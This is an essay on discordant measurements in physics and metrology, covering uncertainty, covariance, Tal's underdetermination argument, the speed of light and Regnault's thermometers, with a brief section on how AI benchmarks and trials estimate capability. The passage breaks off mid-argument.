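# Discordant Measurements in Physics and Metrology and What They Teach About Evaluating AI

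## What it means for two measurements to disagree

Much of metrology, the science of measurement, consists of measuring the same thing in more than one way and comparing the results, because a single instrument's faults are hard to detect from its own readings. The results usually agree within their stated uncertainties, but sometimes careful groups using methods that should give the same value publish results that differ by much more than those uncertainties allow. Physicists have faced such disagreements over the strength of gravity, the size of the proton, the lifetime of the neutron and the expansion rate of the universe. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems face them too, when two reasonable ways of estimating what a system can do give very different answers.

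The terms used to compare two measurements have fairly exact meanings. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), run by eight international scientific and standards organisations, maintains a dictionary called the International Vocabulary of Metrology. Its third edition, JCGM (2012), defines most of these terms.

### The quantity, the error and the uncertainty

The *measurand* is the "quantity intended to be measured", which can differ from the quantity the instrument actually measures. In JCGM's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C. If the workshop is at 23 °C, the rod is longer by about 35 micrometres per metre, and whoever measures it has to correct for the difference even if the instrument worked perfectly. Measuring can also change the quantity. A voltmeter that draws current lowers the voltage between a battery's terminals, so an experimenter who wants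 the undisturbed voltage has to calculate it from the internal resistances of the battery and the meter.

A measurand needs a specification, and no specification is complete. Mari and Giordani, in *Modeling measurement*, give the example of the area of a sheet of paper. Almost anyone would treat the sheet as a rectangle and multiply the two sides, but no real sheet is perfectly rectangular, so the product only approximates its area. JCGM uses the term *definitional uncertainty* for the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in a definition. No instrument can achieve a lower uncertainty than this. A more detailed definition can reduce it, though strictly speaking that definition specifies a slightly different measurand. JCGM treats each fundamental constant as having a single true value, but for most quantities it allows a set of true values, all consistent with the definition.

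*Error* is the measured value minus a reference value. A laboratory can calculate the error when it checks an instrument against a standard of well-known value, but nobody can calculate it when the reference is the true value of the measurand, because that value is unknown. Experimenters can instead give an *uncertainty*, which describes the spread of values they could reasonably attribute to the measurand given the information they have. The *standard uncertainty* is this spread expressed as a standard deviation. If a result is 10.0 ± 0.1 millimetres and 0.1 is the standard uncertainty, then under the usual bell-shaped (normal) distribution there is a 68% probability that the true value lies between 9.9 and 10.1 millimetres.

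Errors differ in how they behave under repetition. *Random error* varies unpredictably from one reading to the next, and averaging reduces it in proportion to the square root of the number of readings: if single readings scatter by 0.6 mm, the mean of a hundred has a random error of about 0.06 mm. *Systematic error* stays constant or varies in a predictable way. A ruler with its marks too close together makes every object look too long, and a hundred more readings do nothing to help. Experimenters who know the size of a systematic error can subtract it. If they only suspect one, they estimate how large it might be, from a calibration certificate or from past experience, and enter the estimate as one more component of the uncertainty. Components from separate causes combine through their squares, so 0.06 mm from scatter and 0.08 mm from the ruler make

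$$\sqrt{0.06^2 + 0.08^2} = 0.10 \text{ mm}.$$

The stated uncertainty combines only the listed components, so it leaves out any error that nobody thought of, however large. Such an error often comes to light only when somebody compares the result with another laboratory's.

Metrologists still disagree about what uncertainty is. Mari and Giordani describe two extreme positions. A realist holds that a table has one true length and that repeated measurements differ because errors hide it. An instrumentalist holds that there is no such length to discover, only values that people assign for their purposes, so some uncertainty is irreducible. Mari and Giordani think the two positions are compatible, because a value can be true of the *modelled* object (the perfect rectangle) while the uncertainty also covers how well the model fits the real one. The dispute also affects the standard dictionary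 of metrology. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), one of its working groups proposed to redefine uncertainty as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". About 450 people gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification. The drafters kept the old definition in the draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which the member organisations received for a vote in April 2026.

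The dispute over whether a quantity has a single true value doesn't change the arithmetic for comparing two results, but it does affect how people interpret a disagreement. Those who believe in a single true value tend to read it as proof of error, while those who doubt that the definition picks out one value can also consider that both results may be correct.

### The test for disagreement

Suppose two laboratories measure the same steel pin. One reports 10.0 ± 0.1 mm and the other 10.5 ± 0.1 mm, both with standard uncertainties. To judge whether the 0.5 mm gap is large, we must know how large a gap their errors could plausibly produce, so we need the uncertainty of the gap itself.

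Call the two errors $e_1$ and $e_2$. The error in the difference is $e_1 - e_2$, and its square is $e_1^2 + e_2^2 - 2e_1e_2$. Averaged over everything that might have happened, the first two terms become the variances, which are the squares of the standard uncertainties $u_1$ and $u_2$. The average of $e_1e_2$ is the *covariance*, which is positive if the two errors tend to go in the same direction, negative if they tend to go in opposite directions, and zero if they have nothing to do with each other. Dividing the gap by its standard uncertainty gives the size of the disagreement in units of *sigma*, after the Greek letter for a standard deviation:

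$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(x_1, x_2)}}$$

If the two laboratories share no source of error, the covariance is zero and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.01} = 0.141$. The gap of 0.5 is then 3.5 sigma. With normally distributed errors of the stated size, chance would produce a gap this wide about once in 2,500 comparisons.

JCGM calls passing this test *metrological compatibility*. Two results are compatible if their difference is smaller than "some chosen multiple" of the standard uncertainty of that difference. JCGM leaves the multiple open, and it varies by field. Two is common in routine work, while particle physicists ask for five before they announce a discovery. JCGM presents the test as a replacement for the older habit of asking whether results stay "within the error", which in practice often meant checking whether the error bars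 overlap. Error bars don't show covariance, which can change the answer a good deal.

To see how much, suppose that both laboratories calibrated their instruments against the same reference bar, and that doubt about the length of the bar accounts for 0.08 mm of the 0.1 mm that each of them states. The other 0.06 mm is each laboratory's own. If the bar is wrong, it pushes both results the same way by the same amount. The covariance is then $0.08^2 = 0.0064$, and the denominator becomes

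$$\sqrt{0.01 + 0.01 - 2 \times 0.0064} = \sqrt{0.0072} = 0.085.$$

The same half-millimetre gap is now a disagreement of 5.9 sigma, which chance would produce less than once in 200 million comparisons. Neither laboratory has changed its result or its stated uncertainty. But the shared error cancels when one subtracts one result from the other, so it cannot help to explain why they differ, and only the two smaller private errors remain to account for the gap. (Had the bar pushed the results in opposite directions, the covariance would have been negative and the disagreement only 2.8 sigma.)

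The same cancellation means that two results can agree closely and both be wrong. If the pin is really 9.7 mm long, but a mislabelled reference bar leads the laboratories to report 10.00 and 10.05 mm, their results differ by only 0.6 sigma, and both are wrong by about three times their stated uncertainty. The comparison tests only for errors specific to each laboratory, so it cannot detect the error they share. Averaging does not remove the shared error either. The mean of two such results would have a standard uncertainty of 0.07 mm if their errors were independent. With the shared bar it is 0.09 mm, and adding a hundred more laboratories that use the same bar could not bring it below 0.08 mm.

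This is why it matters so much to have *independent methods*, meaning methods that do not share their main sources of error. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations* lists no entry for the term. Its closest idea is a *reproducibility condition*, in which different operators at different locations use different measuring systems. That is a weaker requirement, since all the operators may still follow the same procedure or rely on the same reference bar. Independence is also a matter of degree. Two methods with no equipment in common may still use the same handbook value for a physical constant, or the same theory to correct their data. When two methods whose main errors are independent agree, both can be badly wrong only if unrelated mistakes have nearly the same size and direction, which is possible but much less likely than a single mistake in a shared reference bar.

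### Error, or a different quantity

A *discordance* is a disagreement larger than the stated uncertainties can explain. According to JCGM's note on compatibility, if measurements of a quantity thought to be constant are discordant, either a measurement was incorrect, for instance because somebody underestimated its uncertainty, or the quantity changed between measurements.

The first possibility covers more than broken equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's reading, such as the digits on a display, from the result, which is a claim about the object. Deriving a result from a reading requires corrections, a calibration and assumptions about how the instrument interacts with its surroundings. Two teams can get different results from identical readings because they modelled this process differently. The error may therefore lie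 in the apparatus, in a correction, in the theory behind the correction, or in an uncertainty set too low for an otherwise sound value.

The second possibility covers more than change over time. If one laboratory measures the steel rod at 20 °C and another at 23 °C, and neither reports the temperature, their results for a one-metre rod will differ by about 35 micrometres. That is a large discordance for good instruments, yet each laboratory has correctly measured the rod's length at its own temperature. The thermal expansion of steel is well known, so a simple correction brings the two results together. Reconciling results is much harder when nobody yet knows which condition matters, and philosophers have disputed whether the data alone can ever settle which explanation is right.

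### How people estimate what an AI system can do

An AI *capability estimate* is a numerical estimate of how well an AI system can do some class of tasks. Many such estimates come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, a system might solve 60% of a set of 500 programming problems. The score depends partly on *elicitation*, the evaluators' choices about how to get the system to perform the tasks. They write the instructions, choose whether the system may search the web or run code, allow it one attempt or fifty, and set a limit on computing. Any of these choices can change the score while the underlying model stays the same. The score also depends on the *grader*, which determines which answers are correct and may be a program that runs the submitted code against tests, a human expert or another AI model. The grader's mistakes cause errors in the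 score. If the 500 problems are treated as a random sample from a larger pool, sampling alone gives the 60% a standard uncertainty of about 2 percentage points, which doesn't include uncertainty from the grader or the elicitation.

In a *controlled trial*, by contrast, researchers randomly choose which people or pieces of work get help from the AI system, then compare the time taken or the quality of the work with and without it. The answer applies to people working with the system in a particular setting. Readers of both trials and benchmarks usually want to know about a wider range of tasks than anyone tested, and they take a score on 500 problems to stand for "programming". In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the score is a reading and the statement about programming is a result inferred from it. Psychologists face the same gap. A test of English comprehension may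 closely fit a statistical model in which each person's chance of a right answer depends on their ability and the question's difficulty, but the good fit does not establish what the test measures. The encyclopedia explains that one way psychologists check is to see whether different procedures meant to measure the same attribute give consistent results.

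## Error or a different quantity: whether the data can decide

Metrologists tell a story about a retired sea captain on Zanzibar who fires a gun every day at noon. The captain sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker sets that clock by the gun. In *Escape from Zanzibar*, Isaac imagines that the watchmaker hears the gun when the clock reads 12:08. The watchmaker could trust the gun and set the clock back to 12:00, or assume that both are a little off and set it to 12:04. But perhaps the gun no longer marks noon, because the captain has started firing it whenever he feels hungry. In that case neither adjustment makes sense, and the watchmaker can't tell from the eight-minute gap alone whether this has happened.

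In *Individuating quantities* (2019), the philosopher Eran Tal argues that whenever two procedures disagree, no possible evidence can determine by itself whether one of them is inaccurate or whether they measure different quantities. Philosophers call such a choice *underdetermined*. In *How uncertainty and underdetermination allow measurement to produce useful results*, Beauchemin and Staley explain the term broadly, saying that a choice is underdetermined when the available resources, together with the rules for using them, do not single out one option.

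### Tal's argument

Experimenters must correct their readings for systematic errors to get a result, so whether two procedures agree depends partly on the corrections made. The readings alone put no upper limit on a systematic error. Two procedures can therefore measure the same quantity and still disagree by any amount if one has a large enough systematic error. They can also disagree because both are accurate but measure different quantities.

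Measuring the systematic error directly does not settle the question. An experimenter does this by comparing the suspect procedure with a better one, and the gap between them reveals an error only if both measure the same quantity. Tal calls this the *common quantity assumption*, and it is the point in dispute. Adding another procedure raises the same question about that one. So we need to know the errors to tell whether the quantity is the same, but we can't find the errors without already knowing that it is. Agreement does not settle the question either, since procedures that measure different quantities will agree if a systematic error happens to cancel the difference.

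Tal concludes that *foundationalist* criteria for telling quantities apart, which are meant to work without prior judgements about error, are either empty or circular. One such criterion is that two procedures measure the same quantity if their results agree once all errors are removed. This is circular, because nobody can apply it without already knowing the errors. Another is that the procedures measure the same quantity if they respond to the same property of the object. That may well be true, but it is empty because it gives no way of finding out whether they do.

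This need not lead to scepticism about measurement. Beauchemin and Staley recount how the philosopher Larry Laudan answered a similar argument about scientific theories. He pointed out that it supports scepticism only if scientists are limited to deductive logic. In practice they have other methodological norms. Tal, too, thinks scientists can test the common quantity assumption, though only together with other assumptions about how each procedure works.

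### Letting the operation define the quantity

The physicist Percy Bridgman had a much simpler way to tell quantities apart. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Under this view, called *operationalism*, laying rulers end to end and timing an electromagnetic pulse are different operations, so strictly speaking they measure different quantities, "length-1" and "length-2", and their results can disagree without either being wrong.

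Bridgman conceded that physicists have a practical reason to give two quantities the same name, length, as long as the operations that measure them agree within experimental error. But he warned against assuming that they are the same quantity, and he wanted physicists to check this by experiment whenever they extended a concept into a new domain.

Tal's argument is a problem for this concession, which relies on the phrase "within experimental error". If experimental error means only scatter, it shrinks as readings accumulate, and eventually almost any two operations will disagree and need separate names. If it also includes systematic error, there must be some length that an operation can measure incorrectly. But an operation that defines its own quantity cannot have systematic error in measuring it, so Bridgman would need a concept of length that goes beyond the operations, which operationalism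 was meant to avoid. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected, more practically, that operationalists multiply concepts when science needs simple and systematic theories.

*Conventionalists* such as Hans Reichenbach gave human decisions a smaller role. No experiment can verify that a measuring rod keeps its length when someone moves it, because an undetectable force might stretch or shrink everything equally. Reichenbach therefore treated this claim as a rule for using the word "length". A conventionalist can settle a disagreement between instruments by choosing one of them as the standard. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, objects that such choices are less arbitrary than this view suggests. For example, before metrologists rely on a way of standardising time, they test whether the uncertainties claimed for different atomic clocks are compatible.

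### Modelling each procedure

Tal's own proposal is a *model-based account* of measurement. A model here is a simplified description of the object, the instrument and their surroundings. Experimenters can use it to predict the readings for any given value of the quantity, and they work backwards from the actual readings to the value. According to Tal's *Calibration* (2017), measurement outcomes are the ranges of values that make the models predict best and cohere best with each other.

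To find out whether two procedures measure the same quantity, scientists model both in terms of one shared parameter, use the models to correct the readings, and test whether the corrected results agree within the uncertainties the models imply. The models also have to fit what is already known about the quantity, since otherwise the procedures might agree while measuring something else. If the corrected results do not agree, scientists can revise one of the models or give up the shared parameter. The account is *coherentist*, meaning that the justification comes from how well everything fits together rather than from any single foundational statement.

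Atomic clocks show how this works. As Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, recounts from Tal's work, the second is 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular transition in a caesium atom at absolute zero. Nobody can run a clock at absolute zero. A real clock sits in the thermal radiation that its warm surroundings give off, and this radiation slightly lowers the frequency of the transition. The shift grows roughly as the fourth power of the absolute temperature $T$:

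$$\frac{\Delta f}{f} \approx -1.7 \times 10^{-14} \left(\frac{T}{300\ \text{K}}\right)^4$$

For a clock at 80 kelvin the shift is about 200 times smaller than for one at room temperature (about 300 kelvin). Without a correction, the two clocks would disagree by about 1.7 parts in 10<sup>14</sup>, or half a second in a million years. That is 17 times the one part in 10<sup>15</sup> that Physics World quotes as the accuracy of caesium clocks.

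As with the steel rod measured at 20 °C and at 23 °C, the two clocks in a sense measure different quantities, and neither is at fault. With a model of how radiation affects the atom, metrologists can calculate from either clock what the frequency would be at absolute zero. If the corrected values agree, both clocks measure that frequency. The shift counts as a systematic error only because the definition of the second refers to an atom at absolute zero. A physicist studying how heat affects caesium would treat the same shift as the measurand.

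### Two rulers that differ by one per cent

The argument can be made even about two rulers. Suppose that ruler B always reads 1% lower than ruler A. Rods that measure 1,000 mm and 500 mm with A measure 990 mm and 495 mm with B. If each ruler has a standard uncertainty of 1 mm, the two readings for the longer rod differ by $10/\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 7.1$ sigma. The marks on B may be about 1% too far apart, or the rulers may measure two quantities, length-A and length-B, whose ratio is always 100 to 99.

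Both hypotheses predict the same readings for every rod, so measuring more rods cannot settle the question. Agreement between A and another ruler would not settle it either, because the two might share an error or might both measure length-A. A test against a law of physics can also fail to settle it. A pendulum of length $L$ has a period of $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A hundred swings should take 200.6 seconds using ruler A's reading of 1.000 m for the pendulum's length, and 199.6 seconds using B's reading of 0.990 m, a difference that a stopwatch can easily measure. But if the swings take 200.6 seconds, a defender of length-B can reply that 9.81 is the value of $g$ in terms of length-A, and that $g$ is 1% smaller in terms of length-B, so B's reading also predicts 200.6 seconds.

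So the thought experiment supports Tal's claim about what is possible in principle. But the defender of length-B has gained little, because every statement about length-B is a statement about length-A multiplied by 0.99. The supposed second quantity amounts to a different unit. Hempel's complaint about needless concepts applies here, and most people would conclude that somebody had marked ruler B badly. Not every kind of error could plausibly explain the gap, though. If both rulers are steel, B would have to be roughly 860 °C hotter than A for heat to explain it.

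B's readings may instead be correct for a different quantity. Craftsmen who make wooden patterns for iron castings use rulers with marks about 1% too far apart, because iron shrinks by about that much as it cools. If B is one of these rulers, its reading of 990 mm on a pattern is the correct length of the finished casting, not of the pattern. A badly marked ruler would give the same readings, so telling the two cases apart requires a model of how the ruler relates to castings. Anyone can test that model by measuring some cold castings with ruler A.

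### Objections from realists and empiricists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some of the realists' reasons for thinking that quantities exist independently of anyone's methods for measuring them. If quantities had no values of their own, it would be hard to explain what scientists mean by accuracy, or why different procedures so often give similar results. A realist can fairly object to Tal that the gun either marks noon or doesn't, whatever the watchmaker can find out. But this doesn't refute Tal's argument, since the common quantity assumption doesn't require quantities to exist independently of minds. The dispute is over how anyone could know that two procedures measure the same quantity.

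In *The Logic of Measurement*, Thalos (2023) defends foundationalism by separating two tasks that Tal's account does not distinguish: certifying that a quantity such as length is measurable on a certain scale, and establishing its value on a particular occasion. Thalos argues that certification rests on abstract measuring operations and the mathematics of scales, and needs no physical theory of the quantity. But certification does not help with the rulers, because the lengths of rods laid end to end add up correctly with either one. Both rulers would pass, and they would still disagree by 1%.

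The empiricist Bas van Fraassen demands *concordance*, meaning that if proper measurements of a supposed quantity disagree, there is no such quantity. His example is relativity. In classical physics a rod has one length, but in Einstein's theory an observer moving along the rod at speed $v$ measures its length as $\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$ times its length at rest, where $c$ is the speed of light. At 14% of the speed of light the factor is 0.99, so a rod that is 1,000 mm long at rest measures 990 mm. Both measurements are correct, so physicists gave up the single classical length and now speak of length relative to an observer's motion.

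Discordance alone could not have justified this step, since one can always blame the instruments. The case is convincing because the theory predicts the size of the gap from the relative speed. Van Fraassen needs something like Tal's models to decide which measurements are proper, and when concordance is required of corrected results, the requirement comes close to Tal's own test. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang has a related principle of single value, that a real property has at most one value in a given situation. Tal, by contrast, wants to test the common quantity assumption rather than postulate it.

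Isaac offers realists a better reply, because it concerns evidence. Early in the twentieth century, physicists determined Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, in several very different ways. Jean Perrin used Brownian motion, the jiggling of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with falling oil drops, where Brownian motion was a source of noise, and divided it into the known charge of a mole of electrons. The methods agreed on the constant's value, which none of them assumed. They did all assume that matter consists of particles, so in Isaac's view their agreement is not robust evidence for that assumption.

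Isaac adds that numbers are harder to manipulate than categories. Astronomers can redefine "planet" to exclude Pluto, but the distance between 990 and 1,000 is fixed before anyone measures anything. Scientists cannot make repeated results converge just by wanting them to. Isaac takes convergence and increasing precision as evidence for what he calls *fixed-point realism*, the view that successful measurements represent stable points in the world and the distances between them, even if our theories about those points turn out to be wrong.

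Tal and Isaac disagree about what the world's official time scale shows. Timekeepers calculate it as a weighted average of many atomic clocks, giving more weight to clocks that have matched past averages more closely. Tal holds that the resulting stability is knowledge about how instruments behave, and that nobody can divide it into a part due to nature and a part due to people. Isaac answers that no weighting could produce such agreement if the clocks ran erratically, and that repeated checks against caesium keep the scale tied to something outside it. Isaac's answer seems right, but his fixed-point realism applies to measurements that have already converged. It gives little guidance while two methods still disagree, and it does not rule out that people helped produce the convergence.

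### Corrections and forced agreement

Measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s and early 1940s probably shared an error. Isaac reports that Michelson, Pease and Pearson published a value of 299,774 kilometres per second in 1935, based on almost 3,000 observations with a rotating mirror. Over the next six years, other physicists using electrically controlled light signals got 299,771 and 299,776. In 1942 Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4. The modern value is 299,792, about four of Birge's standard uncertainties higher. Earlier, one writer had suggested that the speed of light was falling, and another that it rose and fell in a regular cycle. So both of Tal's explanations, error and a changed quantity, had supporters.

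Birge later noted that eight of the results, from four completely different methods, had agreed about twice as well as expected from their uncertainties. He suspected that an investigator with a new apparatus hunts for sources of error "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!" Every correction may be genuine, but stopping at that point biases the result toward the accepted value.

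Birge had made a questionable correction himself. The rotating-mirror data had a sharp peak and long tails, and based only on that shape, he split them into "good" observations near the peak and "bad" ones that he presumed to contain unknown systematic errors. The good observations alone gave a standard deviation of 6 km/s. All the data together give 13.3 km/s, which puts the modern value less than one and a half standard deviations away.

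A correction is *ad hoc* in this sense if the only reason for it, or for its size, is that it improves the agreement. For any two results, some correction makes them equal, so finding one proves nothing. The correction needs support from something other than the gap it removes.

During the Second World War, British engineers working on Oboe, a radar system for guiding bombers, found that the official speed of light gave systematically wrong distances, and that 299,787.6 km/s removed most of the discrepancy. In the United States, Carl Aslakson had a similar problem with a system called Shoran. After checking other possible errors, he worked backwards from distances that surveyors had measured on the ground and got 299,792.4 ± 2.4 km/s. Two measurements that didn't use the radar discrepancy agreed with his value. Louis Essen had already obtained 299,793 ± 9 km/s from radio waves resonating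 inside a metal cylinder, and in 1950 Erik Bergstrand got 299,792.7 ± 0.25 km/s with light sent over several kilometres. Without these measurements, Aslakson's result could look like forced agreement, since he had adjusted a constant until the radar matched the ground survey.

The correction for caesium clocks has similar support. According to Physics World, different groups' estimates of the thermal shift once varied by about 10%, or 1.7 parts in 10<sup>15</sup>. This was more than the accuracy claimed for the clocks, so a laboratory could pick whichever estimate made its clock agree with the others. Jefferts, Heavner and colleagues (2014) measured the shift directly by comparing caesium clocks running at different temperatures, with an uncertainty five times smaller than that of the best earlier direct measurement. If they had only used the measured difference as the correction, their clocks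 would have agreed automatically, and the agreement would not have been evidence that the correction was right. But physicists had also calculated the shift from the theory of the atom, and the measurement supported the recent calculations. Clocks at three temperatures would give two independent differences, one to determine the only unknown coefficient in the fourth-power law and the other to test the law.

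Experimenters still have to choose which corrections to make. In Beauchemin and Staley's example, someone measuring an object's diameter with a caliper can correct for the temperature of the object, the temperature of the caliper's scale, the roughness of the contact and the looseness of the jaws. Each correction takes extra work and may change the result. Beauchemin and Staley recommend varying such choices and reporting an interval wide enough to cover the resulting changes.

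Widening the uncertainty intervals without justification can also make results agree. Suppose the owners of the two rulers each add 5 mm of uncertainty for "unknown effects". The 10 mm gap then drops from 7.1 sigma to 1.4, and the results become compatible although nobody has learned why the rulers differ. As Isaac notes, the international guide to measurement uncertainty rejects such arbitrary additions. Under the guide, laboratories should list every source of uncertainty separately in a budget so that others can check each one.

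## Comparability: how Regnault chose between disagreeing thermometers

Ruler B always read 1% lower than ruler A, so a change of unit would reconcile them. Thermometers that contain different liquids disagree in a way that no change of unit can remove. To make one, an instrument maker marks the level of the liquid in melting ice as 0 °C and the level in the steam of boiling water as 100 °C, then divides the distance between the marks into a hundred equal degrees. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers made this way have to agree at 0 and 100. In between they don't. Hasok Chang gives these readings in the book *Inventing Temperature*, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on it, reproduces them:

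| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Water is a bad choice because it contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, so the column at first sinks below the zero mark. The choice between mercury and alcohol is harder. An instrument maker who spaces the degree marks equally assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for each degree, and at most one of the three liquids can do that.

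### Why nobody could simply check

Chang calls the difficulty the *problem of nomic measurement*, from the Greek word for law. We cannot observe temperature directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, the height of a column of liquid. The inference needs a law that links the two. To test the law by experiment, we would have to know both the height and the temperature in a series of cases, but we only get temperatures from thermometers, which already rely on a law of this kind. Rudnyi (2025) points out in *The Problem of Coordination* that if we take either alcohol or mercury as the standard, the other expands unevenly.

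In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc published an attempt to get known temperatures without relying on a thermometer. If someone mixes equal amounts of water at 0 °C and 100 °C in an insulated vessel, the mixture should be at 50 °C. For other proportions, a mass $m_1$ at temperature $t_1$ and a mass $m_2$ at $t_2$ should give

$$t = \frac{m_1 t_1 + m_2 t_2}{m_1 + m_2}.$$

De Luc used a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling. Converted to Celsius, the readings at a calculated temperature of 50 °C were 48.3 for mercury, 47.3 for olive oil, 42.1 for alcohol and 24.0 for water. Mercury came closest, and De Luc concluded that nature had provided it for making thermometers.

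The formula holds only if water's specific heat is constant, meaning that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. Suppose the specific heat rose steadily by 10% between 0 and 100 °C. The hot water would then give out more heat per degree than the cold water took in, and the mixture would settle at about 51.2 °C, so a thermometer that read exactly 50 would be wrong. Finding out whether the specific heat is constant requires a thermometer, so De Luc had only replaced an assumption about mercury with one about water.

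Contemporaries noticed this. Most theorists thought of heat as a fluid called caloric, but they disagreed about how it behaved. John Dalton used one version of the theory to argue that the mixtures must be warmer than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy used another to argue that they must be cooler. Dalton wrote in 1808 that until somebody settled the question of specific heat, "it is of little use to mix water of 32° and 212°" (the same two fixed points in Fahrenheit). De Luc's assumption was nearly right, although nobody could have shown that in 1772. Later measurements showed that the specific heat of water varies by only about 1% over this range.

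Gases looked more promising. In 1802 Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac each found that all gases expand by about the same fraction when warmed through the same range, which suggested that the particular substance hardly mattered. Pierre-Simon Laplace tried in 1821 to prove that a gas thermometer gives the true temperature. Laplace supposed that each molecule of a gas of density $\rho$ holds an amount $c$ of free caloric, and that caloric repels caloric. The pressure then comes out as $P = K_1\rho^2c^2$. Laplace took temperature to be the density of the caloric in the space between molecules, which gave $T = K_2\rho c^2$. Dividing one by the other removes $c$:

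$$P = \frac{K_1}{K_2}\,\rho T.$$

At constant pressure, the volume of the gas is therefore proportional to its temperature. Students still learn this gas law, but Laplace had derived it from a substance that doesn't exist. The experiments of 1802 couldn't replace his derivation because, as Chang remarks, the volume of a gas could depend only on temperature and still not increase linearly with it.

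### Varying the glass and varying the air

Henri Victor Regnault measured the physical properties of steam and other gases for the French government, which wanted the data for steam engines. In an 1847 memoir, he set aside the question of which fluid expands uniformly and applied a weaker requirement, which Chang calls *comparability*. A thermometer that gives the true temperature must at least give the same reading whenever the circumstances are the same. So if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree, even if they differ in details of construction that shouldn't matter.

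For mercury thermometers, the detail was the glass. Regnault compared thermometers made of four kinds of glass, each with its own marks at 0 and 100 °C, at temperatures well above 100. Ordinary glass and a crystal glass from Choisy-le-Roi differed most:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in crystal | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 149.80 | 150.40 | 0.60 |
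| 200 | 199.70 | 201.25 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 250.05 | 253.00 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 301.08 | 305.72 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 354.00 | 360.50 | 6.50 |

Thermometers of green glass and Swedish glass gave readings between these two. The air thermometer readings in the first column only label the rows, so the two mercury thermometers contradict each other even if the air thermometer is wrong. *High Temperatures*, an early twentieth-century textbook, reports the same discrepancies. It adds that mercury thermometers never differed by more than 0.3 °C between 0 and 100 °C, so someone who measured only in that range would hardly have noticed the problem.

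Mercury thermometers disagree because the glass bulb expands as well as the mercury, and the column shows only the difference. Mercury expands roughly seven times as much as common glass, so an irregularity in the glass visibly affects the reading. Air expands about 150 times as much as glass, so the bulb matters far less in an air thermometer.

Regnault's air thermometers were bulbs that kept the air at a constant volume while the experimenter measured its pressure. Apart from small corrections, such as one for the expansion of the bulb, the temperature follows from the pressures at the two fixed points:

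$$t = 100 \times \frac{P - P_0}{P_{100} - P_0}$$

Regnault varied the density of the air. One thermometer held air at a pressure of 763 mm of mercury at 0 °C, and the other held air at 583 mm, about three quarters as dense. At the highest temperature in the series, the pressures had risen to 1,697 and 1,297 mm. The temperatures calculated from them were 339.68 and 339.39 °C, a difference of 0.29 °C. The difference was smaller at every lower temperature. In another series, one thermometer held nearly twice as much air as the other, and they differed by at most 0.13 °C up to 324 °C. These measurements are the source of the figures of "more than 5°C" for mercury and "about 0.3°C" for air that Granados Mateo quotes in *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

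Part of this agreement comes from the way Regnault graduated the instruments. Between 0 and 100 °C, the pressure of air that starts at 760 mm rises by 0.003665 of its initial value per degree, while the pressure of air that starts at 3,655 mm rises by 0.003709. If the thermometer with denser air were graduated using the coefficient for the thinner air, it would read about 101.2 °C in boiling water. Regnault avoided this by determining both fixed points separately for every instrument. His test therefore compared only the shape of the curves along which the pressures rise, and not how fast they rise overall. The shape was the question at issue, since mercury, alcohol and water thermometers also agree at the fixed points.

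Regnault's method also seemed circular. Some of the air sat in thin tubes outside the heated bulb, and he measured its temperature with a mercury thermometer, having just discredited mercury thermometers. Chang defends this step. The tubes held little air and stayed at moderate temperatures, where mercury thermometers agree well, so any error was small. Regnault also tested whether the final readings agreed. Errors from the mercury thermometer could have made the air thermometers disagree, but they agreed.

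Hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers stayed within about 0.2 °C of air thermometers, which Regnault took to be within experimental error. But sulphur dioxide, which liquefies easily, read almost 3 °C lower than air near 320 °C. So whether gas thermometers pass the test depends on which gases count as one type. They fail if every gas is included. Regnault limited the type to air and used only air thermometers above 100 °C. A defender of mercury could likewise have limited the type to mercury in ordinary glass, but would then have had to show that thermometers made from different batches of ordinary glass agree.

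### What the test can establish

Two mercury thermometers that read 360.5 and 354.0 °C at the same temperature are evidence against using mercury only if that temperature cannot have two values at once. This assumption is Chang's *principle of single value*, which he doesn't think logic or experience can prove. He calls it an ontological principle, which people hold because they cannot accept anything that violates it as part of reality. He allows that such principles may turn out to be false.

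Regnault's test required almost no assumptions about heat. When a prediction fails, any of the assumptions behind it may be wrong, a point associated with the physicist Pierre Duhem. De Luc assumed that mixing conserves heat and that the specific heat of water is constant, so someone whose thermometer did badly in his test could blame either assumption. In Regnault's test, once the experimenter is sure that both mercury thermometers are at the same temperature, a difference of 6.5 °C can be blamed on little except the thermometers. The test doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be. But a user who knows only that an instrument is a mercury thermometer cannot rely on its readings at 350 °C.

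Passing establishes much less. Suppose that where the true temperature is $\theta$, every air thermometer reads

$$t = \theta + \frac{\theta(100 - \theta)}{1000}.$$

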